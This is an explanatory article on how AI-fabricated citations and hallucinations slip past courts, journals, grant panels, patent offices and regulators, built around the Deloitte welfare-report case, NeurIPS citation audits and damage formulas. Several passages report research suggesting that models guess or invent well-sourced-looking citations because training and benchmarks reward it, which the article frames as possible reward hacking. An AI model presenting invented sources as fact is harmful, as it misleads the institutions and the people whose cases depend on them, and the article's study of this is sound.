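# Where AI errors do the most damage: institutions that take submissions on trust

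## What does it mean for an institution to take submissions on trust?

Courts, scientific journals, research funders, patent offices and regulators make decisions from documents that outsiders write. Their staff check part of each document and accept the rest. This worked fairly well for a long time, because a convincing document took effort to write, someone signed it, and anyone who lied in it risked punishment. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write an equally convincing document in minutes, and some of what they write is false.

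An Australian case from 2025 shows how little checking can happen. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report cost A$439,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). On 1 July, three days before the final version was due, an official emailed Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" in the footnotes. The list, which DEWR (2025) later released under freedom-of-information law, contains nine broken web links and three problems with page numbers. In the email's schedule for the week, the department had a day to comment and Deloitte had a day to address the comments and remove the draft watermark before delivery, but nobody was assigned to check whether the works in the footnotes existed.

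Several sources cited in Deloitte's report did not exist. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a query passing on a welfare academic's concerns, and DEWR (2025) released it in a second batch of documents. The report cited, on five pages, a book by Lisa Burton Crawford about the rule of law and Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, but Crawford confirmed that there was no such book. Five days later the department received a follow-up about a quotation that Deloitte had attributed to a "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name is Davies, and the order has no paragraph 25 or 26.

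The official who clicked through the links could hardly have found any of this. In a later line-by-line check of the footnotes, also in the DEWR files, reviewers wrote "Unable to find" next to several entries and "This report does not exist" next to one article. Nearly all of these entries cited books, articles or reports without a web address, so there was no link to click.

The department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote to Deloitte in September that the department had "expected the highest level of quality assurance". That seems reasonable for the price, and most institutions expect something similar from the people who send them documents.

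### The definition, and what it leaves out

A trust-based setting is an institution or procedure that acts on most submissions without checking their content. A submission is any document that someone gives an institution to act on, such as a legal brief, a journal article, a grant or patent application, a company's filing, or a comment on a proposed rule. The signer is the person answerable for the submission, even if another person or an AI wrote it.

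The word "content" matters in that definition because every institution checks something. A court clerk turns away a brief that runs over the page limit, and a funder's staff send back an application with a missing form. Like DEWR's twelve items, those are checks on form, and a false document can pass all of them. Institutions also fit the definition to different degrees, since an office can check some content and take the rest on trust. Patent examiners search for earlier inventions that would defeat an application, but they don't repeat the applicant's experiments.

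### What made trust workable

The effort of writing used to filter out many poor submissions, though nobody had designed it to. A brief with forty apt citations was decent evidence that its writer had spent days reading cases, since even a bluffer would have had to learn nearly as much as an honest lawyer to produce one. Readers could therefore roughly judge a document's substance by its appearance.

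Institutions keep that habit even when a submission took little effort to write. In 2023 a group of Australian academics sent a parliamentary inquiry a submission with case studies of wrongdoing by large consulting firms. Google's chatbot Bard had made up the case studies, according to Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal*. The accused firms included Deloitte, which has therefore been both a source and a victim of AI errors. The committee published the submission. The Senate's clerk, Richard Pye, later explained that its contents had "seemed plausible", according to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*.

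The second reason an institution can take submissions on trust is that a named person signs them. A signer who could lose a licence, a job or standing in the field has a reason to check the document before the institution sees it. Checking is also easier for the signer than for the institution, because the writer ought to know where each claim came from. Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools to lawyers, says attorneys must check all facts and citations before filing, as they always had to. In an English judgment quoted on the blog Barnold Law (2025), the court told those with responsibility in the legal profession to ensure that litigators comply with their duties to the court.

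This support was always weaker in some cases. A self-represented litigant, who brings or defends a case without a lawyer, signs the papers but has no licence to lose. In a large firm, the person who signs may not have written the footnotes or know who did.

AI errors can also bring penalties. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reported that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs were full of AI-generated citations, many of them to cases that did not exist. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, less than a quarter of the contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release from the Australian Greens, a political party with an obvious motive to criticize the firm. By December the government was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, which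 could cost the firm much more.

A penalty deters people only as far as they expect to be caught, and it's hard to say how often they are. CBA National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* points out that Canadian research on fictitious case citations counts only the ones that judges and adjudicators notice and write about. In the Deloitte affair, Finance Department officials told a Senate hearing that they had learned of the errors from the press.

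### Who checks what

The usual arrangements in five settings look roughly like this, though they vary a good deal between countries and between institutions of the same type.

| Setting | Taken on trust | Checked | Who signs | Who could object | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | That cited cases exist and support the point; facts that nobody disputes | Disputed points; some citations, by judges and their staff | Lawyer or self-represented litigant | The opposing party | Fines, costs, professional discipline, sometimes loss of the claim |
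| Peer review | That the experiments took place and the data are genuine; most references | Methods, reasoning, originality | Authors | Reviewers before publication, readers after it | Retraction, investigation by the employer |
| Grant panels | Pilot results, references, much of the track record | Merit of the plan, eligibility, budget | Applicant and host institution | Panel members; rivals rarely see the application | Rejection, repayment, a ban on applying |
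| Patent offices | Experimental results; usually, that the invention works as described | Novelty and inventiveness against earlier publications | Inventor or applicant, often with a patent attorney | Competitors, mostly after publication or grant | Loss of the patent, discipline for the attorney |
| Regulators | Much of a company's own data; who wrote a public comment | Completeness; selected data, through audits and inspections | Company officer; for a public comment, often nobody accountable | Rivals, whistleblowers, the public where filings are open | Fines, withdrawal of approval, prosecution; very little for a false comment |

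The column on who could object deserves attention because outsiders found the errors in both Australian cases. In one, an academic who knew the literature noticed a book that should not have been there. In the other, the errors were found by a party accused of things it had not done. Senator Richard Colbeck told the hearing that iTnews covered that "it wasn't until the submission was published" that the matter got sorted out. Both outsiders could see the document and had some reason to care. A grant application has no such reader except the panel.

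The column on what institutions check slightly overstates how much they check. Peer review is supposed to catch bad reasoning, fabricated data and plagiarism, and *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) lists the last two among the aims of review. But reviewers mostly work from the manuscript, which can be well reasoned even if the experiment it reports never took place.

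### Why institutions check so little

Checking submissions more thoroughly would be expensive. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers worldwide spent well over 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, and that the time of US reviewers alone was worth more than US$1.5 billion. Journals mostly don't pay for this work, and they are finding it harder to get people to do it. At five Elsevier journals, the share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017. Those hours cover only reading the papers, and repeating the experiments would often cost about as much as doing them the first time.

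So light checking is a deliberate economy, or at least a defensible one. Suppose a fraction *p* of submissions contain a serious error, a check catches a share *d* of those errors, each one that gets through does damage *L*, and a check costs *c* per submission. Checking every submission is worth the money when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check costs $500 and catches 80% of serious errors, each of which does $20,000 of damage. If one submission in a hundred has such an error, checking a thousand submissions costs $500,000 and catches eight errors, preventing $160,000 of damage, so the office is right not to check. If the rate is one in twenty, the same checks catch forty errors and prevent $800,000 of damage, so the office should check. Legal scholars have made a version of this argument in defence of light patent examination.

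The sum depends heavily on *p*, and *p* was low partly because writing took effort and signers were careful. An institution that worked out its checking policy under those conditions, or more likely drifted into it, can't assume the policy still makes sense once they change. The cost *c* doesn't fall just because writing got easier. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, describes a law professors' paper on careless AI text in which the recipient has to read twice and correct errors that the sender declined to catch.

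The argument has two further weaknesses. The formula counts all the damage, but an institution tends to count only the damage to itself, and a bad decision often hurts someone else, such as a patient, a welfare recipient or the other side in a lawsuit. The formula also treats all checks alike, though some are quick. Checking whether a book exists takes a few minutes. Deloitte's report had well over a hundred footnotes, so looking them all up might have taken someone a couple of days, which would have cost little compared with A$439,000.

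It is less clear whether it would have prevented much harm. Deloitte insisted that the corrections left its findings and recommendations unchanged, while Rishniw said the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis. One citation supports Rishniw's view. The report justified a recommendation about how to structure the system by citing an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under a title he never used. According to the journalist's query, the real article is on a different subject and argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The recommendation may still be sensible, but it had less support than a reader would have thought.

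### Hallucinations and fabricated citations

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by making that prediction over and over. Many current products also let the model search the web or consult a database while it writes.

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, adds that hallucinations appear plausible and can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Their plausibility makes them a problem for institutions that judge documents by how they read.

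A fabricated citation is a reference to a source that does not exist, or whose details do not match any real source. People who study them told Nature that AI-generated ones commonly combine fragments of genuine publications, which one company head calls "Frankenstein" citations. The citation to Crawford's nonexistent book was one of these, since the author and publisher are real and Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles. A citation can also name a real source that doesn't support the claim, and someone has to read the source to catch that, because looking up the title won't reveal it.

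### Carelessness and fraud

Two people might file the same fabricated citation for different reasons. One asked a chatbot for sources and believed the answer without looking anything up, which is careless error. The other committed fraud, knowing that the source was invented and meaning the institution to rely on it. A third person might suspect that some of the references are wrong and file anyway. Lawyers call this recklessness, which falls between the two and is probably common among people in a hurry. Any intent belongs to the person who submits the text, since, as Shao argues, hallucinations come without beliefs or communicative goals.

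The difference between deception and honest error matters a lot for penalties. Eldar Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, argues that professional liability rules presume intentional misconduct, so polished fabrications that nobody intended can fall outside them (Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, 2026). His claim is too strong for courts, since American judges can sanction a lawyer for failing to make a reasonable inquiry before filing, without proof of a lie. It fits other settings better, because US rules on research misconduct exclude honest error, and an American court will not strike down a patent for deceiving the patent office without proof of intent.

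It is nearly impossible to show intent from the document alone. Reviewers of Deloitte's footnotes also found a misspelt name, a wrong publication year, a wrong report number and a Senate report credited to the wrong committee. Tired people have always made mistakes like these, and a reader can't tell from the page whether the cause was fatigue, a chatbot or forgery. An institution that treats every false citation as fraud will punish some people who were only careless, but accepting "the chatbot did it" gives forgers an excuse.

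DEWR learned about the cause from Deloitte, a piece at a time. On 22 August the firm wrote that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only", according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, but the invented court quotation then turned up in the body of the report. On 2 September, Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance that DEWR had agreed to let it use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. The firm disclosed in the same letter that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte told Finance that DEWR already knew the cause. Rishniw replied that "at no point" had anyone at the firm told DEWR that AI was behind it.

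## How do AI errors get past checks built for human authors?

Deloitte admitted using generative AI to complete citations, which is one of the worst tasks to give a language model working from memory. Researchers can now explain why fairly well.

### Why a model invents details

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). None gave the correct title or the correct year, 2001.

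*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, traces such answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word. It can learn spelling, grammar and the format of journal references from millions of examples because they follow patterns. A stranger's birthday doesn't, so if the date never appeared in the training text, the model can only produce a plausible one.

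The paper proves a lower bound on such errors by comparing writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods of the same kind, and label a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

*e* ≥ 2*s* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *e* is the share of the model's output that is false, and *s* is the share of the pile that is mislabeled. *V* and *E* are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and *δ* is the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies in its training text. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. *δ* is normally small after pretraining. So a model that would be bad at sorting true birthdays from false ones must also state many birthdays wrongly, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

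A related result implies, as a rule of thumb, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear often, so models rarely get them wrong. Page ranges, volume numbers and third authors are much more like birthdays, so models should get them wrong more often.

Tests on medical references fit this account. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave models without web search 69 passages, each with one reference missing, and asked them to fill it in. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97% of the time, the year 96%, and the full author list 52%. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author and invented coauthors.

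Post-training, the later stage that turns a word predictor into an assistant, removes many errors. But developers choose between models partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore raises a model's expected score. If benchmarks deducted three points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% confident. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

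OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can decline to answer. In the biomedical test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of the prompts and had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10% of all responses. About a fifth of the references it did supply were still fabricated.

Asking for citations makes fabricated ones more common, at least in smaller open models that have been through post-training. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of smaller open models, with and without a request for at least two academic citations. The request raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. In raw pretrained models, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, partly because those models seldom cited anything. Asking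 for a longer answer had a much smaller effect. Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but concludes that this is "possibly, but not proven", since simply following the request would produce the same result. The cause hardly matters for courts and journals, because their documents need citations and people will ask for them.

How often models invent citations depends a good deal on whether they use web search. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, the 13 proprietary models invented almost no statute sections when they had a search tool, while some small models that rarely used the tool invented about a fifth of the sections they cited. Without search, the five 2026 models in the biomedical test fabricated 35% of their references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that the newer open models it tested cite far more than their predecessors, so with search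 off, each answer contains more fake references on average. It conjectures that training with search tools teaches models a habit of citing that persists when the tools are missing. A judge or reviewer cannot tell from the finished document whether the model searched.

### When polish stops being evidence

A tidy document is evidence of a careful writer only to the extent that careful writers produce tidy documents more often than careless ones do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of careful lawyers and 15% of careless ones file briefs with perfectly formatted citations. A clerk who sees such a brief should multiply the odds that its writer was careful by six. If chatbots let 90% of careless lawyers file such briefs too, the multiplier falls to one, and the formatting no longer helps the clerk judge whether the writer was careful.

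*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) makes the same point about conversation. It argues that people are usually hard to fool because fluent, confident speakers risk their reputations if their confidence turns out to be misplaced, whereas a model is fluent but has no reputation at risk. The argument is a little too strong for institutions, where a signer still takes responsibility for the document. But the signer's fear of embarrassment used to influence every line, because the signer or a colleague had to write it. Now it does so only if the signer goes back and reads the document.

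Naboulsi also built a crude stand-in for a busy reader who judges by appearance. The program was trained only on surface features of citations, not on whether the sources exist. It chose the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

### One hundred fabricated citations at NeurIPS

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, ran its citation checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted to the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its staff reviewed whatever the software flagged and reported 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the 100 citations by what was wrong with them.

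| Ansari's category | Share | Example | Shortcut it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", in a real engineering journal that never published it | "The title and journal sound right" |
| Partial corruption | 27% | Nine power engineers who did publish together in 2020, under a title they never used | "I know these authors" |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | A valid preprint number that opens a different paper by other people | "The link works" |
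| Placeholder | 2% | A benchmark paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" | None |
| Semantic hallucination | 1% | A fitting but nonexistent title, credited to a researcher who wrote similar pieces that year | "That sounds like something they'd write" |

The same types of error appear in other fields. A model in the biomedical test gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with an identifier that led to an orthodontics paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a computing education reference with a real title and the correct venue, but every person credited was a prominent researcher in the field who hadn't written it. Models may generally tend to credit well-known researchers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which documents a sharp rise in nonexistent references across four large collections of papers, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched some of the invented references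 to real researchers. Those researchers had 69% more publications than the ones credited in comparable genuine references.

Ansari's headline finding is that every one of the 100 citations combined at least two kinds of failure, which would explain how they beat several shortcuts at once. I would be wary of that figure, 

because Ansari gave every citation both a primary and a secondary category, which more or less guaranteed the result. The categories also overlap. A wholly invented citation is meant to have an invented identifier too, yet some in that group carry a valid one that opens somebody else's paper.

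The two placeholders suggest a simpler explanation for most of the misses. Anyone who saw a reference to "Firstname Lastname" would have known it was fake, so the reviewers of those papers probably never read the reference list. Ansari had no record of what reviewers looked at and no sample of fakes they caught, so the study can't show whether they took shortcuts, or which ones. The Deloitte affair is better evidence of a shortcut, where an official clicked the links and reported the broken ones.

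Ansari classified the whole sample alone, so we don't know how often a second coder would have disagreed. The data come from GPTZero, which profits when fake citations look common and hard to spot, and they cover one conference in one field. The company's tool looks for sources that don't exist, so it would have missed real papers cited for claims they never made.

### Errors copied from earlier errors

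One of the 100 citations, to a computer vision paper that doesn't exist, had already appeared in an early version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari, who found the match, infers that a language model learned the citation from that preprint and reproduced it. That is possible, but a person could also have copied it, or a chatbot with web search could have found it there.

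An undetected error spreads when it is copied into later documents, decisions or training data. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that models trained on papers with fake references may repeat and amplify them over generations. So far this seems rare for citations. Fifty of the 69 passages in the biomedical test had appeared in print with a known fabricated reference, and models given those passages almost never reproduced it, usually making up a different one instead.

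False pages can reach AI answers more quickly through search, because the model doesn't have to be trained on them first. *New sources of inaccuracy?* gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results, repeating as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented book because the citation leads to a real page that supports the claim.

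### What volume does to the catch rate

Cheap writing also means more submissions, and the effect on an office with fixed staff is easy to work out. Suppose it can afford to check *K* submissions and receives *N*, and picks which to check at random. A faulty submission then gets a check with probability *K*/*N*, or with certainty if *K* is at least *N*. If a check finds an error that is there with probability *q* (the *d* of the earlier cost formula), then

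catch rate = *q* × min(1, *K*/*N*)

In an invented example, an office can check *K* = 2,000 submissions, its staff catch a share *q* = 0.8 of the faulty ones they check, and 2% of submissions are faulty. If 2,000 submissions arrive, 40 are faulty, the staff check them all and find 32, and 8 get through. If 6,000 arrive, 120 are faulty, but the staff check only about 40 of those and again find 32, so about 88 get through. Submissions have tripled and undetected errors have grown elevenfold, although the average submission is no worse. If the faulty share also rose to 5%, about 220 would get through.

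Offices rarely choose at random, and one that can guess which submissions are risky will do better than the formula. Staff under pressure may also check everything faster, which lowers *q* but isn't necessarily a mistake. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts, each containing an error, against companies' financial statements. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup per draft, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Nine lookups would therefore find about three errors if spread over nine drafts, but only one if spent on a single draft. The experiment didn't test whether human checkers show the same pattern.

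Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of nonexistent citations get past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv, and they blame rapid growth in submissions. The moderators also don't systematically audit reference lists, so *q* for this type of error was probably low even when fewer papers arrived.

### Signers who stop checking

All this would matter less if signers caught the errors first. But a signer, like the office, has to weigh the time a check takes against the time an escaped error would take up. *Counting the Bandages* uses example figures of 3 minutes to look up a line and 10 hours to deal with an error that escapes. A full check in that example takes 27 minutes, so it is worth doing only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

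A more accurate tool can therefore let more errors reach the institution. Suppose 20% of a tool's drafts contain an error, and the signer, knowing this, checks every draft and catches nine errors in ten. Then 2% of the drafts reach the institution with an error. If a better tool gets only 4% of drafts wrong and the signer reasonably stops checking, all 4% arrive, twice as many as before. These numbers are invented too, but Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* calls this drift away from checking "learned carelessness", a habit that grows out of repeated success. It is an essay written with the help of chatbots and offers no new data.

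Experiments show that people accept wrong answers from AI. In *Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot, and the experimenters secretly varied whether it was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without the chatbot got about 46% right, compared with 71% when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. People can tell good advice from bad to some extent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted 77% of correct suggestions and 61% of incorrect ones on difficult questions.

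*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction required extra effort. Looking up a case or a journal article takes that kind of effort.

None of these experiments tests someone in the position of a lawyer whose tool has been right for six months. The nearest evidence comes from people labelling data for AI systems. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that they missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one version of the task, where one item in ten was a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and adding more people's judgments did not reduce the misses.

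Seeing an AI fail can make people more attentive again, at least for a while. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people supervise AI, recalled that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it". People whose tools rarely fail get few such reminders, and only when they notice the failure.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

A signer might ask a second chatbot to review the first one's draft, and an overloaded office might do the same with what it receives. This helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of errors independently, 4% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% still get through.

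Language models fall somewhere between those extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer. So an office that buys the best available checker may get one that tends to make the same mistakes as the signer's tool.

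Switching to a different kind of AI checker may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models grading work against written criteria, even on high-effort settings, repeated nearly all the errors that a different kind of AI judge made with confidence. Shared training could explain this, but the study couldn't rule out that the human graders who set the standard disagreed with each other or followed unwritten conventions.

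AI readers may also be swayed by the presence of a citation. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) gave seven models claims with citations attached. On average, both real and fabricated citations raised the rate of false output. With true claims, however, a fake citation made some models more accurate, perhaps because it prompted a closer look.

Using several checkers is better than using one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers. Together, the AI reviewers caught 93 and missed seven, and all of them struggled to notice when something was missing from a paper. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and the test didn't count false alarms. Searching a library catalogue for a cited title avoids the blind spots that AI reviewers share, because the catalogue doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but the search wouldn't catch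 a real title credited to the wrong people.

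## How can the most vulnerable settings be identified?

Comparing trust-based settings requires estimating the harm done by each undetected error as well as counting the errors. An office that lets 88 faulty submissions through may do less damage than one that lets three through, if the 88 contain misspelt names and the three lead to wrongful evictions. There doesn't seem to be a standard ranking. The method below is improvised from five criteria, and nobody has validated it.

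Four conditions from *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) make a useful first filter. AI-written material is likely to overwhelm human review when errors can cause severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical test can settle whether a submission is correct, a reviewer or organisation answers for the errors it lets through, and anyone can submit. Patent examination, court filings and peer review meet all four conditions. A hospital whose own doctors use AI to help with diagnosis does not, because making text easier to produce doesn't bring it more patients.

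### Five criteria

| Criterion | Meaning | Evidence that could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of submissions (*N*) | Submissions that the institution acts on in a year | The institution's own records |
| Error share (*e*) | Share of submissions with a material error, meaning one that could change the decision | A thorough check of a random sample |
| Catch rate (*d*) | Share of material errors that someone finds before anyone relies on the submission | Planted errors, or two separate checks of one sample |
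| Harm (*h*) | Average damage when someone relies on an undetected error | Compensation paid, the cost of redoing decisions, follow-up of the people affected |
| Spread (*s*) | Average number of decisions that one undetected error affects, counting the first | Tracing copies through later documents |

Only *N* is easy to get. Estimates of the error share can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) re-examined an audit of 50 survey papers about language models, the first version of which had reported that 17% of the citations led nowhere. The audit's software had read the citations from PDF files, where it ran identifiers together with the text that followed, and it had recovered no citations at all from 16 of the papers. Working from the papers' source files, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, less than a hundredth of the first figure.

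Those 13 references were in four of the 50 papers, or 8%. The formula uses a share of submissions, so 8% is the better starting point, although a fake reference isn't always material.

Institutions also received faulty submissions before chatbots existed. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues used the rate of untraceable references before the end of 2022 as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. By August 2025 the rise had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for papers in law and the social sciences. Someone using the five criteria could do the same by calculating the damage with values from before and after chatbots, then subtracting the first result from the second.

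Retraction and complaint counts are not a reliable measure of the catch rate. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) explains that they combine how often problems occur, how likely someone is to notice them and how quickly, and whether anyone then takes formal action. An office that never notices an error will therefore have none on record.

Planting known errors and counting how many the staff find is more reliable, and Naito recommends it for noticing when overloaded reviewers start to miss more errors. Two people can also check the same sample separately. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the sample probably contains about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 errors. If the two tend to miss the same kinds of errors, the true number is higher.

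A third way is to follow known errors through the process. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with their published versions, and 85% of the nonexistent references were still there. That suggests the process catches about 15% of such errors. Papers that no journal accepted aren't in the sample, so the true rate could be higher.

### Two invented settings

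The five criteria multiply:

expected damage = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × *h* × *s*

The first three terms give the number of undetected errors, assuming one error per faulty submission, and Naito uses the same expression. Here *d* is the catch rate for the whole setting, so it already accounts for submissions that nobody checks. In the earlier cost formula, *d* was the catch rate of a single check.

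Take a court system that receives 100,000 contested briefs a year. Two per cent contain a material error, and opponents and judges catch 90% of those. Let one unit be the damage from an average undetected error in such a brief, and suppose that the errors don't spread. The damage is

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 200 units

A small procedure might have one official who decides 5,000 applications a year on paper, with no opposing party to see them. As before, 2% are faulty, but the official catches only 10% of the errors. Each undetected error does 20 times as much damage, perhaps because someone loses a home, and it affects two decisions because another agency copies the first.

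5,000 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 20 × 2 = 3,600 units

The small procedure handles a twentieth as many submissions as the courts but does 18 times the damage. It would also attract much less attention, because the courts catch 1,800 errors a year and the official catches 10. Anyone who ranked the two by known incidents would think the courts were 180 times worse.

In a real comparison, records would supply *N*, and audits could supply *e* and *d*. But *h* and *s* would mostly be guesses, and here they greatly affect the result. With both set to 1, the small procedure does 90 units of damage, less than half as much as the courts.

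### What the product leaves out

A total of 3,600 units could mean small losses for thousands of companies or ruin for a few dozen families. The formula treats these as equal and ignores whether the victims had any say in the submission.

It also doesn't account for whether the harm can be undone. Naito mentions a 2020 paper that led the World Health Organization to pause the hydroxychloroquine arm of a major trial. The paper was based on data that nobody could verify, and it was later retracted. A pause can end once the error is found, but a deportation is much harder to reverse. Timing also matters, because an error found after the deadline for appeals may be permanent and has had longer to spread.

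Multiplying averages also assumes that the errors that escape detection are as harmful as the average error. This is doubtful in contested cases, where the other side looks hardest at whatever would hurt it most. The errors it misses are probably milder than average, so the formula may overstate the damage in these cases.

The formula also leaves out the harm to honest people. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) describes how evaluators start to reward all work at its average value once telling careful work from cheap imitation takes more effort than it is worth. Suppose half the work is careful and worth 100, and the other half is careless and worth 20. Everyone gets 60. If careful work costs 70 to produce, the careful producers leave, the average falls, and the next most careful group faces the same choice.

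Cao also sorts fields by how far checking has eroded. It has eroded least in clinical medicine, followed by legal practice, where penalties keep lawyers checking, and then academic publishing, where volume has overwhelmed reviewers. It has eroded most on online content platforms, which pay for attention however the content was made. This is the closest thing to a published ranking, but it rests on a handful of examples for each field and doesn't consider how much harm an error does.

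### Errors that replicate

Spread is the hardest of the five to measure, and Haber gives the fullest account of it. Haber's "Invisible Ripple Effect" begins when a professional relies on a fabricated source. Others then cite that professional's work, and the falsehood gains authority each time. Haber thinks AI errors spread further than human ones because one model can give the same false answer to lawyers at many different firms. Because the lawyers found it separately, they seem to confirm one another.

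The evidence for that second route is better in software than in law. In a study that Haber cites, up to 21.7% of the software packages that AI models recommended didn't exist, and 43% of the invented names came up consistently when researchers repeated the query. The pattern may be different for citations, since models in the biomedical test described earlier usually made up a new reference instead of repeating a known fake.

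Haber sorts the possible responses into five stages, according to how far an error has travelled. They fit the formula quite well.

| Stage | What happens | Input it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Developers improve training data and build in fact-checking | Lowers *e* |
| Containment | The tool makes a user confirm that they have checked a result before exporting it | Lowers *e* |
| Control | Opponents, reviewers and auditors look for errors already in professional work | Raises *d* |
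| Mitigation | Citation services and databases flag errors that have already shaped decisions | Lowers *s*, and sometimes *h* |
| Resilience | Licensing boards update their guidance every two years, and a national clearinghouse collects error reports | Keeps the other four up to date |

Haber also names kinds of work that no opponent reviews, including contract drafting, companies' internal legal analysis and compliance filings. These are good places to look for low catch rates.

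The theory is untested. Haber offers no method for detecting the effect, says it becomes visible only in retrospect, and warns that a lack of known entrenched errors doesn't prove there are none. The warning is fair, but it means that finding no such errors could never count against the theory. Anyone who gives a setting a high value of *s* should be able to point to at least one chain of copies.

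### When rare checks raise the error share

The formula treats the error share and the catch rate as separate, but people may take less care when they know that nobody checks. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model this for journals and conferences. They define verification pressure as

Λ = *R* × *C* / *B*

where *R* is the number of claims arriving, *C* is the cost of getting decisive evidence about one claim, and *B* is the reviewers' total capacity. The cost depends on how decisive the evidence is, so a five-hour check that is only half decisive counts as ten hours. If 1,000 claims arrive, each costs ten hours and reviewers have 5,000 hours, then Λ = 2 and half the claims get a real check. The chance of a check is *v* = min(1, 1/Λ), the same shape as the earlier catch-rate formula. Reviewers judge the rest by appearance.

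The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is then

*ρ* = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *v*)² × *r*)

where *r* compares the variance of reviewers' errors when they judge by appearance with the variance of true quality. In the paper's invented examples, a field with Λ = 2 and *r* = 5 has a correlation of 0.67, and one with Λ = 10 and *r* = 100 has a correlation of 0.11.

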